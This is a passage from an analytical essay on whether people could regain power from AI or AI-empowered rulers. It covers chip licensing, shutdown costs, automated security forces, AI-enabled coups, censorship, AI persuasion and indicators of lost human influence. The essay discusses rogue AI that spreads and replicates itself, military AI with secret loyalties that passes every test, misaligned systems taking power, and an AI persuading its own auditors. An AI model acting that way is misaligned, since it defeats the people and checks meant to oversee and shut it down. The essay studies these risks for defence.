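Refusing to sell new chips is much slower, because the old ones keep working. If a tenth of a data centre's working chips failed each year, it would take between six and seven years to lose half of them. A dominant side could spend that time learning to make its own chips. Refusal weakens a side sooner if it needs rapid growth to stay ahead.

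In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed a faster method, in which chips would run only with a valid licence and stop by themselves when it lapsed. Nobody would need to reach the building to switch them off. If licences lasted 30 days, whoever wanted to keep the AI running would have to renew them every month. Axios notes that versions of this technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them, and that countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into every cutting-edge chip. A ruler who captured the licensing office could also switch off everybody else's chips, and the safeguard would then help to entrench that ruler.

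The least promising methods are those meant for an AI system that has already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assessed three for RAND, a US research organisation. He chose options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach:

- **Electromagnetic pulses** from nuclear explosions in space might damage the electronics and power grids that the AI needs. Nobody can know how well this would work without trying it, and the buildings that house large computers would shield them to some extent. Other nuclear powers might also take it for a first strike and respond in kind.
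- **A global internet shutdown** could slow the AI's spread, but the network has so many alternative paths that a complete shutdown is unlikely. Essential services would fail in the meantime.
- **Specialised AI programs** could hunt down the rogue system. This is speculative, and people might lose control of the hunters too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. His conclusion applies to the hardest case, an AI that can function without human maintainers. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which he thinks are probably a critical part of any overall strategy.

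All of these methods also require officials to know what to attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack. Officials who suspect a foreign government will prepare a very different response from those who suspect software running in their own country's data centres.

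### Who can afford a shutdown?

Even if a switch works, using it may do too much damage once banks, hospitals and delivery networks run on AI. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that business workflows could stop overnight if a model became unavailable. The article adds that smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few frontier models.

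A simple model shows how dependence weakens the switch. Let *H* be the harm that a dangerous AI system would do if left running, *C* the cost of a shutdown, and *s* the chance that the shutdown works. An official who thinks the system is dangerous with probability *q* should order the shutdown if the harm it can be expected to prevent, *q* × *s* × *H*, is greater than *C*. The official therefore needs to be more than *C*/(*sH*) confident. With *H* set at 1,000 units, the required confidence is:

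| Cost of shutdown | If it is certain to work | If it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2% |
| 300 | 30% | 60% |
| 600 | 60% | over 100% |

In the last case, society has become too dependent on the system to turn it off. Even an official who was certain of the danger would leave it running, although nobody has taken control of the switch and it may work as well as it did when engineers installed it.

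A permanent loss of human power is so bad that *H* should far exceed any harm from a shutdown, if officials see the whole loss coming and weigh it properly. But in a gradual loss, each month of delay adds only a little to the danger, while the shutdown would empty the shops this week. Officials are also more likely to lose their jobs over a blackout they caused than over a slow decline that began before they took office.

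Being able to stop only part of a system would help, since hospitals could stay connected while advertising was shut off. The Kill Switch Act proposes a graduated response, from slowing a system to shutting it down, and MuleSoft, a software company, already sells a product that can halt one request, one agent or an entire company account. But the most essential services would be exempt from shutdown, so AI would keep running where it had the most power over people.

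Fallbacks are a more reliable way to limit the harm from switching AI off. A hospital can lose its newest program with less disruption if it can return to an older, simpler one. Returning to human staff is harder if they have lost the skills. In a long standoff, people would usually have to give in first, because a city is in trouble after a few days without food deliveries, while a stored model is intact after a month without electricity.

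### Will compute remain a human lever?

The case for optimism is that the hardware is concentrated. The most powerful AI systems need large data centres, which are hard to hide and use enormous amounts of electricity. The best chips come mostly from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A few governments acting together could therefore restrict the supply to everyone. A commentary published by Fortune (2026) argues that people could shut down advanced AI development worldwide by controlling or eliminating the chips.

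AI already runs on phones, laptops and company networks. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that in an emergency "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. Her point holds if the aim is to remove every copy, because the chance of complete success falls as the number of sites grows. If people had an independent 95% chance of success at each site, they would stop all the copies at five sites 77% of the time, but at fifty sites only 8% of the time.

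To regain power, people need to deprive the dominant side of enough compute that it can no longer run the economy or an army, which doesn't necessarily require removing every copy. On the same assumptions, and with sites of equal size, they would shut down 95% of its compute on average, whether it had five sites or fifty. A few copies on stolen laptops could not govern a country. Their survival would matter mainly if they could obtain more computers and spread again.

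The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models on some of the skills they would need to replicate themselves. Models can now perform many of these skills in controlled tests, but the institute cautions that this does not show a model could replicate itself under real conditions. A real attempt would require several skills in sequence, while people tried to stop it. If, for illustration, each of five steps had a 60% chance of success, a single attempt would succeed about 8% of the time. Twenty independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 80%, so it matters a great deal whether anyone notices the failed attempts.

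People would have much less control over compute if AI systems also ran the power stations and chip factories. Today a data centre eventually stops working if technicians stop repairing it and nobody delivers new parts, so people can shut it down slowly but dependably without a special switch. If AI systems could maintain and replace their own hardware, people would lose this option and would have to attack a functioning industry to shut them down. Automated institutions that nobody steers could also bring this about without resisting anyone, simply by replacing technicians with cheaper machines.

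A human group that commands AI could block a shutdown sooner, by refusing to obey the order. Anthropic complied with an order it disagreed with, but it was in a country where the government could have enforced it. A fine of $20 million a day doesn't threaten a company if nobody can collect it, and a court order to disconnect a data centre works only if someone is prepared to go there and carry it out. If the same group commands both the data centres and the forces that would have to close them, people can't use compute as a separate route back to power, because they would first have to get past the guards.

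## Can rulers be resisted when enforcement no longer needs people?

Rulers depend on soldiers, police officers and officials to enforce their orders, and any of them can refuse, stall or ignore offences. This limits rulers even in countries without fair elections or independent courts. If machines did the same work, a ruler could act without those people's cooperation.

This section is mostly about a human group that rules by commanding AI. AI systems that control the means of force themselves are a different problem, because there is no human ruler for anyone to desert.

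### How a revolt succeeds

A revolt usually starts with a few people taking a large risk. As more join, the police can arrest a smaller share of them, so the protest may keep growing until the ruler must make concessions or use force. But force can backfire, as Stephan and Chenoweth put it in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), because violence against unarmed people can anger the wider public, bring foreign sanctions and lead the regime's own supporters to stop obeying. Stephan and Chenoweth also argue that soldiers can defect more safely when the crowd is unarmed, since they need not fear that the rebels will kill them.

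*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) describes how security forces in Serbia refused orders to shoot at demonstrators in 2000. Rulers can also lose support outside the security forces. In South Africa, many white business owners came out in favour of the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

Once some people defect, others have more reason to follow. An officer who would serve a secure ruler for decades doesn't want to be the last one fighting for a ruler who is about to fall. Suppose ten army units keep a ruler in power, and the ruler falls if six or more defect. One unit will defect unprompted, another once one has defected, another once two have, and so on. All ten defect, although nine would have stayed loyal if no other unit had defected.

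### How often revolts work

Stephan and Chenoweth collected data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede. They classified each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

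Stephan and Chenoweth found that, among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, defection by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. They counted only large-scale breakdowns in obedience, not individual desertions. These breakdowns occurred in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. However, contrary to their expectations, they found no significant effect when they tested whether nonviolent methods made defection more likely. The evidence that defection helps revolts is therefore stronger than the evidence that nonviolent methods cause defection.

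Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a mass defection of soldiers or police, which is some evidence that people could resist automated forces. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and bureaucrats may change sides when the security forces do not, as in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. But the figures probably understate how much soldiers mattered, because a ruler who expects the army to refuse may never give the order to fire, leaving no defection to record. AI could also replace the bureaucrats who might otherwise change sides.

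The data also omit would-be nonviolent campaigns that governments crushed in their infancy. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that they could not include these, so their success rates are probably too high. Automated surveillance would have much of its effect at this early stage, and a regime that used it well might face hardly any campaigns large enough to enter the data.

Chenoweth later extended the record to 2019 and found that revolts had become less successful.

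| Campaigns | Nonviolent, succeeded | Violent, succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019, campaigns that had ended | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

In the 1990s, 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. The later work defines success slightly differently, as victory within a year of the campaign's peak, but that difference can't explain so large a fall.

Governments may have learned how to defeat protest, for instance by infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence before they have broad support. Chenoweth gives more weight to changes in the movements themselves, which rely too heavily on demonstrations, neglect strikes, and have shrunk. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Governments have also become slightly more willing to kill. According to Peace Science Digest, 92% of nonviolent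 campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, compared with 80% between 1900 and 2006.

AI is not to blame for most of this, since participation began to fall in the 2000s, before police forces had much facial recognition. But better surveillance could make the trend worse, because people who expect the police to identify them have a good reason to stay at home. In the data, a movement whose supporters stayed at home for this reason would look like one that had failed to attract supporters.

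### What automation removes

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways security forces tie a government to the people it rules. If a government antagonises its forces too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The forces can also refuse particular orders, either as organisations or as individuals.

Automation weakens both. A government whose drones can hold the capital has less to fear from a resentful army, and the drones have no relatives in the crowd. Even a government that isn't planning a dictatorship could want such forces, both to keep up with rivals and because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, AI systems don't take bribes or build power bases of their own if their owners can control them. An elected government could therefore remove this check for ordinary reasons and leave the automated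 forces to a successor who wants to abuse them.

A ruler may not need to automate much. In the example with ten army units, suppose the ruler replaces one unit, picked at random, with machines that always obey. If that unit was third in line to defect, only the first two defect, because the fourth is waiting for three others. The ruler loses power only if at least six units defect, which now happens only if the machines replaced one of the last four in line. Automating a tenth of the force has cut the ruler's chance of losing power from 100% to 40%.

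This result depends on each unit waiting for exactly one more defector than the unit before it. Suppose instead that two units would defect unprompted, two more after one defection, two more after two defections, and so on. Then all nine remaining human units defect, whichever one the ruler replaces. Partial automation therefore protects a ruler best against opponents who would defect only if they saw others do so first.

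Machines would also make it easier to seize power in the first place. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They describe three routes:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that person, and then no longer needs supporters for a coup.
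- **Secret loyalty.** The leaders of an AI project build systems that appear to serve their official owner but secretly serve the project's leaders. Military robots, for example, could pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or company leaders keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking until they are strong enough to seize power.

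Each route reduces how many people have to agree and how many could reveal the plot. If plotters need twenty recruits, and each recruit has an independent 5% chance of informing on them, the plot has a 36% chance of staying secret. With two recruits, the chance is 90%.

Secret loyalty is the hardest route to guard against with ordinary military discipline, because the robots would follow the army's orders until the day of the coup. Officers who checked their obedience would find nothing wrong, and the army would believe it was in command.

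The safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors propose largely match these routes. AI companies should set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their most capable systems with several parties. Governments should oversee the leading AI projects more closely and buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. All of this has to happen early, because once a small group has the machines it needs, nobody can easily make it submit to an audit.

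### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps rulers comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether local security agencies there bought facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduced unrest. They matched 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts.

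The agencies did buy more after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area below the province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Local conditions might have driven both, so Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Weather affects whether people protest but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

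Measuring whether facial recognition reduced unrest was harder. Places with more unrest buy more of the technology, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how much unrest rose in each prefecture in weather that usually favours protest. Where security agencies had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought surveillance cameras, the effect fell by half or more.

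Two further checks support the view that policing caused the difference. Cameras without facial recognition did not effectively suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. But the main estimate is not very precise. Its simplest version is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, though it becomes somewhat firmer after adjusting for population.

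Many protests still happen after a reduction of a quarter, and local protests are much smaller than a revolution. The study also provides no evidence on whether officers would obey an order to shoot. But revolts have to grow out of smaller protests, so a tool that stops some of those protests early could prevent a cascade that it couldn't stop later.

Two other findings bear on whether a regime's advantage would last. A year after police departments bought the technology, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol duty, so the officers most likely to face a crowd were becoming a smaller part of the force. And in the two years after an AI firm won its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, it produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary commercial customers. Security spending in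 places with unrest therefore helped develop better tools for controlling unrest, which is a modest real example of compounding entrenchment, the process that strict permanence would require.

Beraja and colleagues don't think that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, though they qualify this with "yet".

Their data concern software that finds people. Officers still had to make the arrests, and the study gives no example of a government putting down an uprising with machines alone. Kulveit and colleagues likewise treat autonomous military units as a still-growing capability. Automation so far seems to have reduced the number of people a ruler needs to watch a population much more than the number needed to physically control it. Defection therefore remains possible, but it increasingly depends on a smaller group.

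### Would automated forces still need people?

Armed machines need fuel, ammunition, spare parts and repairs, and the people who provide them could refuse. Their refusal could substitute for that of soldiers only if they are hard to replace and able to organise, and if the ruler's stocks run out before the revolt ends.

Delay is a serious weakness of resistance by mechanics. A soldier who won't shoot protects the crowd immediately, but a drone whose mechanic stops work keeps flying until it next breaks down. If 5% of the working drones failed each week and nobody repaired them, just over half the fleet would still be flying after three months.

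A small workforce is also easier to keep loyal. A ruler who replaced 100,000 soldiers with 1,000 technicians could pay each technician up to a hundred times a soldier's wage from the same budget, if the machines cost nothing. Even after paying for the machines, the ruler might have plenty left for bonuses. The technicians would also work far from the streets and wouldn't have to see the people their machines were attacking.

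Machines also need someone to command them, and that person could turn on the ruler. Automation may even make a palace coup more tempting, since whoever seizes the command system gains the whole army at once. But a coup would usually replace one ruler with another. The threat of one makes the ruler less secure but adds little to the exit probability, which rises only if people have a better chance of regaining power.

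### Could AI systems refuse unlawful orders?

Soldiers can refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd, and developers might build the same refusal into the machines that replace them. This would restore some of the discretion that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It could even be stronger than human refusal, because every copy of the system would refuse together, leaving the ruler with no force.

The same uniformity means the safeguard can fail all at once. Suppose each of 100 officers has an independent 5% chance of refusing an illegal order. The chance that at least one refuses is over 99%, and one refusal might prompt others. If the ruler instead has 100 copies of a single AI system, and there is a 5% chance that its training makes it refuse, there is a 95% chance that none of the copies refuses.

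Rulers could also test in advance whether an AI system would refuse to carry out a massacre. They can't stage a convincing massacre to see which of their officers would object, but they can put the system through thousands of simulated ones. If it refuses, they can retrain it and try again. Built-in refusal therefore only works if the ruler can't alter or replace the system. Someone outside the ruler's control would have to approve changes, and the machines would have to stop working without that approval.

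The word "unlawful" is also a problem, because a ruler who controls the legislature can make it legal to shoot protesters, and one who controls the courts can have them rule that it was already legal. Developers could instead list forbidden acts, such as firing on unarmed crowds or helping to cancel an election. The list would still apply if the law changed, but it would give whoever wrote it a say over what future governments can do.

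Building armed machines that can disobey creates another danger. A system that wrongly classifies an elected government as illegitimate might ignore an order to stand down. One way to limit this danger is to let the system refuse to attack but require it to stop whenever it is told to. A machine that refuses to attack is much less of a threat to other people than one that attacks against orders. Even this rule could help a usurper, who might order machines defending the government to stop.

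### Would several forces check each other?

A country could divide its automated forces between separate commands, each with AI from a different supplier. *AI-enabled coups* recommends buying from several suppliers, which would make it harder for one company to build a secret loyalty into the AI of every command.

Dividing an army protects against a coup only if the forces the plotter hasn't captured would resist. Suppose a plotter has an independent 10% chance of capturing each of three forces. If the plotter needs all three, the chance of success is 0.1%. But if any one force could suppress the population while the others stood aside, the chance rises to about 27%. Splitting the army then makes a coup almost three times as likely as it would be under a single command with the same 10% chance of capture.

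The forces need separate software and suppliers as well as separate commands. Three commands that use the same model, or install updates from the same company, could all be compromised by one hidden loyalty, and the plotter's chance would go back up to 10%. Rival forces are also expensive because they duplicate equipment, and they may end up fighting each other, so any government under military pressure from abroad will be tempted to merge them.

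Of these replies, division seems the most useful against a human group, because it doesn't rely on one system having the right values. But outsiders must be able to inspect the forces, and the division must be in place before anyone captures them.

### When AI systems hold the force

If AI systems controlled armed force for their own purposes, much of how revolts work would no longer apply. A ruler cares about legitimacy, foreign sanctions and the loyalty of business owners, and a protest puts pressure on all of these. An AI system unaffected by them would have less reason to make concessions. It would also have no soldiers whose desertion could bring it down. The nearest equivalent to defection would be a split between AI systems with different goals, and people could benefit only if one side wanted their help.

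An AI system that won't obey an unlawful order protects people from a human ruler, but the same ability to disobey makes it dangerous if its own goals are bad. Splitting forces between suppliers would do little to reduce this danger if all the suppliers' systems had learned similar goals.

The two cases may be hard to separate in practice. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from their users', to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize the country, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the AI did hand power back to the plotters, the comment adds, that would be evidence that its training to follow instructions had worked.

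This gives ambitious rulers a selfish reason to keep some armed people around. A ruler who isn't sure of the machines might want human guards at the data centres and human officers who could shut the weapons down, and those people could refuse orders, as soldiers have always been able to. The protection would last only while the ruler distrusted the machines, and each year the machines obeyed would weaken the case for paying the guards.

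## Could people notice the loss and organise against it?

Strikers need to know when to stop work, and an officer thinking of deserting needs to know what the other officers will do. A dominant side that controls what people know could therefore prevent a revolt without arresting anyone.

People trying to regain power need information to see that power has shifted, to know that others see it too, and to agree on what to do. Blocking any one of these steps may be enough to stop the attempt.

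### Why private knowledge isn't enough

Suppose 900 of a town's 1,000 residents want to march on the governor's office. The guards can arrest only a few hundred people, so each of the 900 would march if at least 500 others did. Nobody knows how the others feel, so everyone stays home.

Now suppose every resident receives a private letter with the result of an honest poll, which found 900 people willing to march. Everyone knows that most of the town is willing, but doesn't know whether anyone else has seen the result. A resident who thinks the neighbours haven't seen it will expect them to stay at home, and will stay at home too.

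If someone reads the result aloud in the town square, every resident hears it and sees the others hear it. The result is then common knowledge, which means everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The residents still need a plan. If 450 of them march on Monday and the other 450 on Friday, the guards can arrest both groups.

### What Chinese censors removed

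The best evidence on which of these steps a government fears most comes from China. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded posts before censors could read them and later checked which ones had disappeared. Overall, censors removed about 13%.

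King and his co-authors looked for bursts of discussion in 85 topic areas, found 87, and identified the event behind each. They classed an event as having "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or crowd, concerned someone who had organised protests before, or involved the kind of nationalist feeling that had previously led to protests. Censors deleted about 80% of the posts that took a side on such events, but only about 10% of those on other news and government policy. In both cases, they were as likely to delete posts that supported the government as posts that attacked it.

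For example, censors left up a post calling one city's government shameless and its officials corrupt, but deleted one that praised the government's housing policy and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou. They also deleted posts about a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had sent crowds to the shops but had nothing to do with politics. The main exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they removed all the time.

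This evidence is observational, and it misses posts that websites blocked before publication. In *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), the same researchers therefore ran an experiment. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts, randomly varying whether each account wrote for or against the government and which events it wrote about. Writing about a collective action event raised the probability of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points. Taking the government's side made no consistent difference.

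The censors thus seem to have let people see what was wrong but focused on stopping them from learning that others were acting. King and colleagues describe the Chinese people as "individually free but collectively in chains". This focus on collective action explains why the censors deleted even supportive posts, since people who read praise for the police for breaking up a protest still learn that there was a protest. Leaders can also use criticism to learn which local officials are making people angry, and replace those officials before anyone takes to the streets.

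Freedom to complain about AI would therefore be weak evidence that people could still organise against it.

These findings call for caution because the researchers inferred the censors' purpose from what they deleted and did not measure whether the deletions prevented any protests. One Chinese sociologist they cite counted 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010, so censorship didn't prevent them all. The studies also could not observe people who kept quiet out of fear, and the data are more than a decade old. The explanation is also disputed. *Dilemma of Criticism*, another study of Chinese censorship, contrasts it with Tai's (2014) view that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

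### Filtering without censors

Chinese censorship in 2013 needed many people. Two-thirds of the sites in the experiment used automatic filters, but these relied on keywords and were bad at identifying posts about protests, so human censors had to read posts and correct the mistakes. King and colleagues also set up their own social media site, and the company that supplied its software advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this they estimated that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, in addition to those working for the government.

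AI language models can judge what a post means, so a government could probably now automate most of this work. It would then no longer depend on tens of thousands of people who might leak their instructions or let a post through.

The dominant side could also filter what people read instead of what they write. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to get more and more of their news and culture through AI systems that select, interpret and personalise it. This filtering is harder to notice than deleted posts. Chinese sites often left a notice where they had removed a post, but if an AI assistant leaves a protest out of its news summary, the reader sees no sign that anything is missing.

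Such a filter could work even if it were incomplete. If the assistants in the example town hid the plan from half of the 900 willing residents, only 450 would know when to march, which is too few to do so safely.

Personalised news could weaken common knowledge even if nobody is trying to hide anything. Readers of a newspaper's front page know that thousands of others have seen it, but readers of a personalised summary don't know what their neighbours' summaries contain. This could make it harder for people to organise against automated institutions that nobody steers.

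### Can AI talk people out of resisting?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems are more persuasive than people who are good at persuasion. It first appeared in June 2026 and now includes a follow-up survey from September. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with a human or an AI system, without being told which.

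In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much their ratings changed on average, compared with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Change they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
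| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

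The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

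In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

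None of this shows that AI can decide an election. The participants were paid volunteers, and a campaign would struggle to get millions of voters to talk to an AI for fifteen minutes. A small donation is also a much less serious decision than a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which talking to AI shifted voters' preferences, and reports that political campaigns already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. But they also cite 59 randomised experiments on political advertising that found only small effects, and suggest that a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness.

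An assistant that people already consult every day wouldn't have this problem of reach, and it could repeat its message before the effect faded. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or only maintain it, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

The dominant side could stop people organising without changing what those people want, by persuading some of them that others won't act. In the example town, it could convince 400 of the 900 willing residents that their neighbours will stay at home. The other 500 would then each have only 499 companions, one too few, and would stay at home as well. The experiments didn't test this kind of persuasion. It might be easier than changing someone's opinion of a policy, because people have little direct evidence of what strangers intend to do.

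### Advice and decisions that nobody can check

Officials would normally be among the first to notice that an institution had stopped responding to people. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. They would still sign the laws, but would choose from options an AI had selected and described. To check its advice, they might have to ask another AI.

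AI persuasion is most dangerous if the systems have goals of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

The number of decisions is also a problem, because inspectors can check only a small sample, which will usually reveal common errors but miss a few decisive ones. Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a day for a government, and 50 inspectors each check 20 of them at random. Together they see 1,000 decisions, or one in a thousand. If 1% of all decisions are bad, the sample will contain about ten bad ones, so the inspectors should notice. But if power depends on ten crucial decisions among the million, the chance that they see even one of those is about 1%.

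The inspectors would also have to understand what they were inspecting. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that laws written and interpreted by AI could eventually become too complex for people to follow without AI help. Anyone who wanted to challenge such a law would then need help from the same kind of system that wrote it.

### Losing influence while getting richer

People usually notice a loss of power because it hurts them. Relative disempowerment might not hurt, since incomes could rise and public services could improve while people's influence shrank.

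In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, which gives ordinary people a large say in what it produces. Suppose the economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while this share falls to 14%. Consumers would be twice as rich, spending 140 units instead of 70, but most production would serve something else.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern technology has helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. A flourishing human culture could likewise coexist with a much larger one made by and for machines.

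People's influence is also hard to observe while they are getting what they want. A government might provide good hospitals because voters would otherwise remove it, or because its AI systems happen to recommend them. Voters can't tell the difference until they want something the systems don't recommend, and by then they may have lost the means to insist on it.

Elections could add to the false reassurance if they continued after losing most of their effect. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions would focus on visible crises and neglect the slower loss of human influence. Sahoo supports this with simulations, so the claim is better read as a hypothesis.

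### Which warning signs could be measured?

Kulveit and colleagues propose directly tracking human influence over the economy, culture and politics. They suggest what to measure but provide no measurements. The table lists their main indicators, with an assessment of how practical each one is now.

| Indicator | Could anyone measure it now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of output | Yes, from existing statistics | May fall only after influence has gone |
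| AI's share of output, separate from labour and capital | Only roughly | National accounts count AI as capital or as a purchased service |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Not without reports from companies | A manager may simply approve what AI suggests |
| AI spending that nobody supervises | Partly, from payment records | Nominal supervision would hide it |
| Share of popular content that people made | Partly, by sampling | Much work is a mixture, and detectors make mistakes |
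| AI's ability to persuade people | Yes, by experiment | Ability is not the same as use |
| Complexity of laws | Yes, from length and readability | Laws were complicated before AI |
| Whether democratic procedures still change outcomes | Partly, by comparing policy with public opinion | AI may have shaped the opinion |

The easiest indicators to measure are mostly the least direct. Wages, for example, could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified economic model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. In that model, someone who watched only wages would see improvement during most of the decline in human influence.

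Companies' decisions would be more informative, but someone would have to make companies report them. A regulator could collect override rates, as Shu and Wei suggest for software operations, and ask what happened after each override. Such a requirement would be easier to introduce before companies came to depend on the systems.

A published indicator can also help people organise. If everyone sees the same official figure on the same day, they know that others have seen it too, whereas people who worry privately may not know that others share their concern. A law could go further by setting a threshold and an agreed response in advance, for example by requiring a public vote on AI's role in government once AI makes a certain share of decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues still list where such thresholds lie as an open research question, and a dominant side that controlled the statistics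 could keep the published figure below any threshold.

### How AI could help people organise

AI could also make reversal easier. The 50 inspectors could use an AI system of their own to read all million decisions and pick out the few that deserve human attention. Journalists and campaigners could use AI to search contracts and budgets that nobody has time to read today.

AI can both inform and mislead people. Luettgau and colleagues (2026), whom Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents. They argue that AI persuasion should be compared with the persuasion it would displace, much of which is already selective or misleading.

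Kulveit and colleagues suggest building AI delegates to represent people's interests in negotiations too fast for humans, and tools that help groups cooperate and bargain. One such tool could solve the example town's problem by letting each resident secretly promise to march on Monday if at least 500 others made the same promise. It would reveal the promises only once enough people had signed, so nobody would have to risk going first.

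However, whoever ran the system would hold a list of everyone willing to march. Residents could use it to start a revolt, but if the governor ran the system, the guards would know whom to arrest. Similarly, the inspectors' AI is useful only if the government under inspection can't instruct it to overlook things.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides in a dispute could use the best AI systems, the companies that build them could still influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. People would be safer with several independent suppliers or, if they had enough compute, with models they could run on their own computers.

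How much AI helps people also depends on who is dominant. A human group in power could order its companies to make their AI assistants refuse to help organise protests. If AI systems with their own goals held power, people might be using those same systems to plan their resistance. Automated institutions that nobody steers have no reason to obstruct organisers, so AI tools would probably be most useful against them, once people had noticed the loss.

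Outsiders could test for some kinds of interference by adapting King, Pan and Roberts's experiment. They could open many accounts with an AI assistant and ask matched questions, some about a government's failings and others about how to join a protest against it. If the assistant answered questions about the failings freely but evaded those about the protest, this would match the pattern the researchers found in China. The accounts would have to look ordinary, because a supplier that recognised the testers could give them better answers than other users.

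## How do elected autocrats entrench themselves, and how do they lose?

An autocrat who keeps holding elections can lose one, so he needs enough control over the rules of political competition to keep winning. Dozens of governments have sought that control since the Cold War, and political scientists have studied the results. In all these cases the dominant side is a human group, usually a governing party, that relies on officials and police rather than AI.

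### Elections that are real but unfair

Political scientists call this kind of regime competitive authoritarianism, a term Levitsky and Way introduced in 2002. Opposition parties compete seriously for power and occasionally win it, but the incumbent abuses the state to put them at a disadvantage.

Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, start from four tests of democracy that most scholars accept:

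- Elections are free, fair and competitive.
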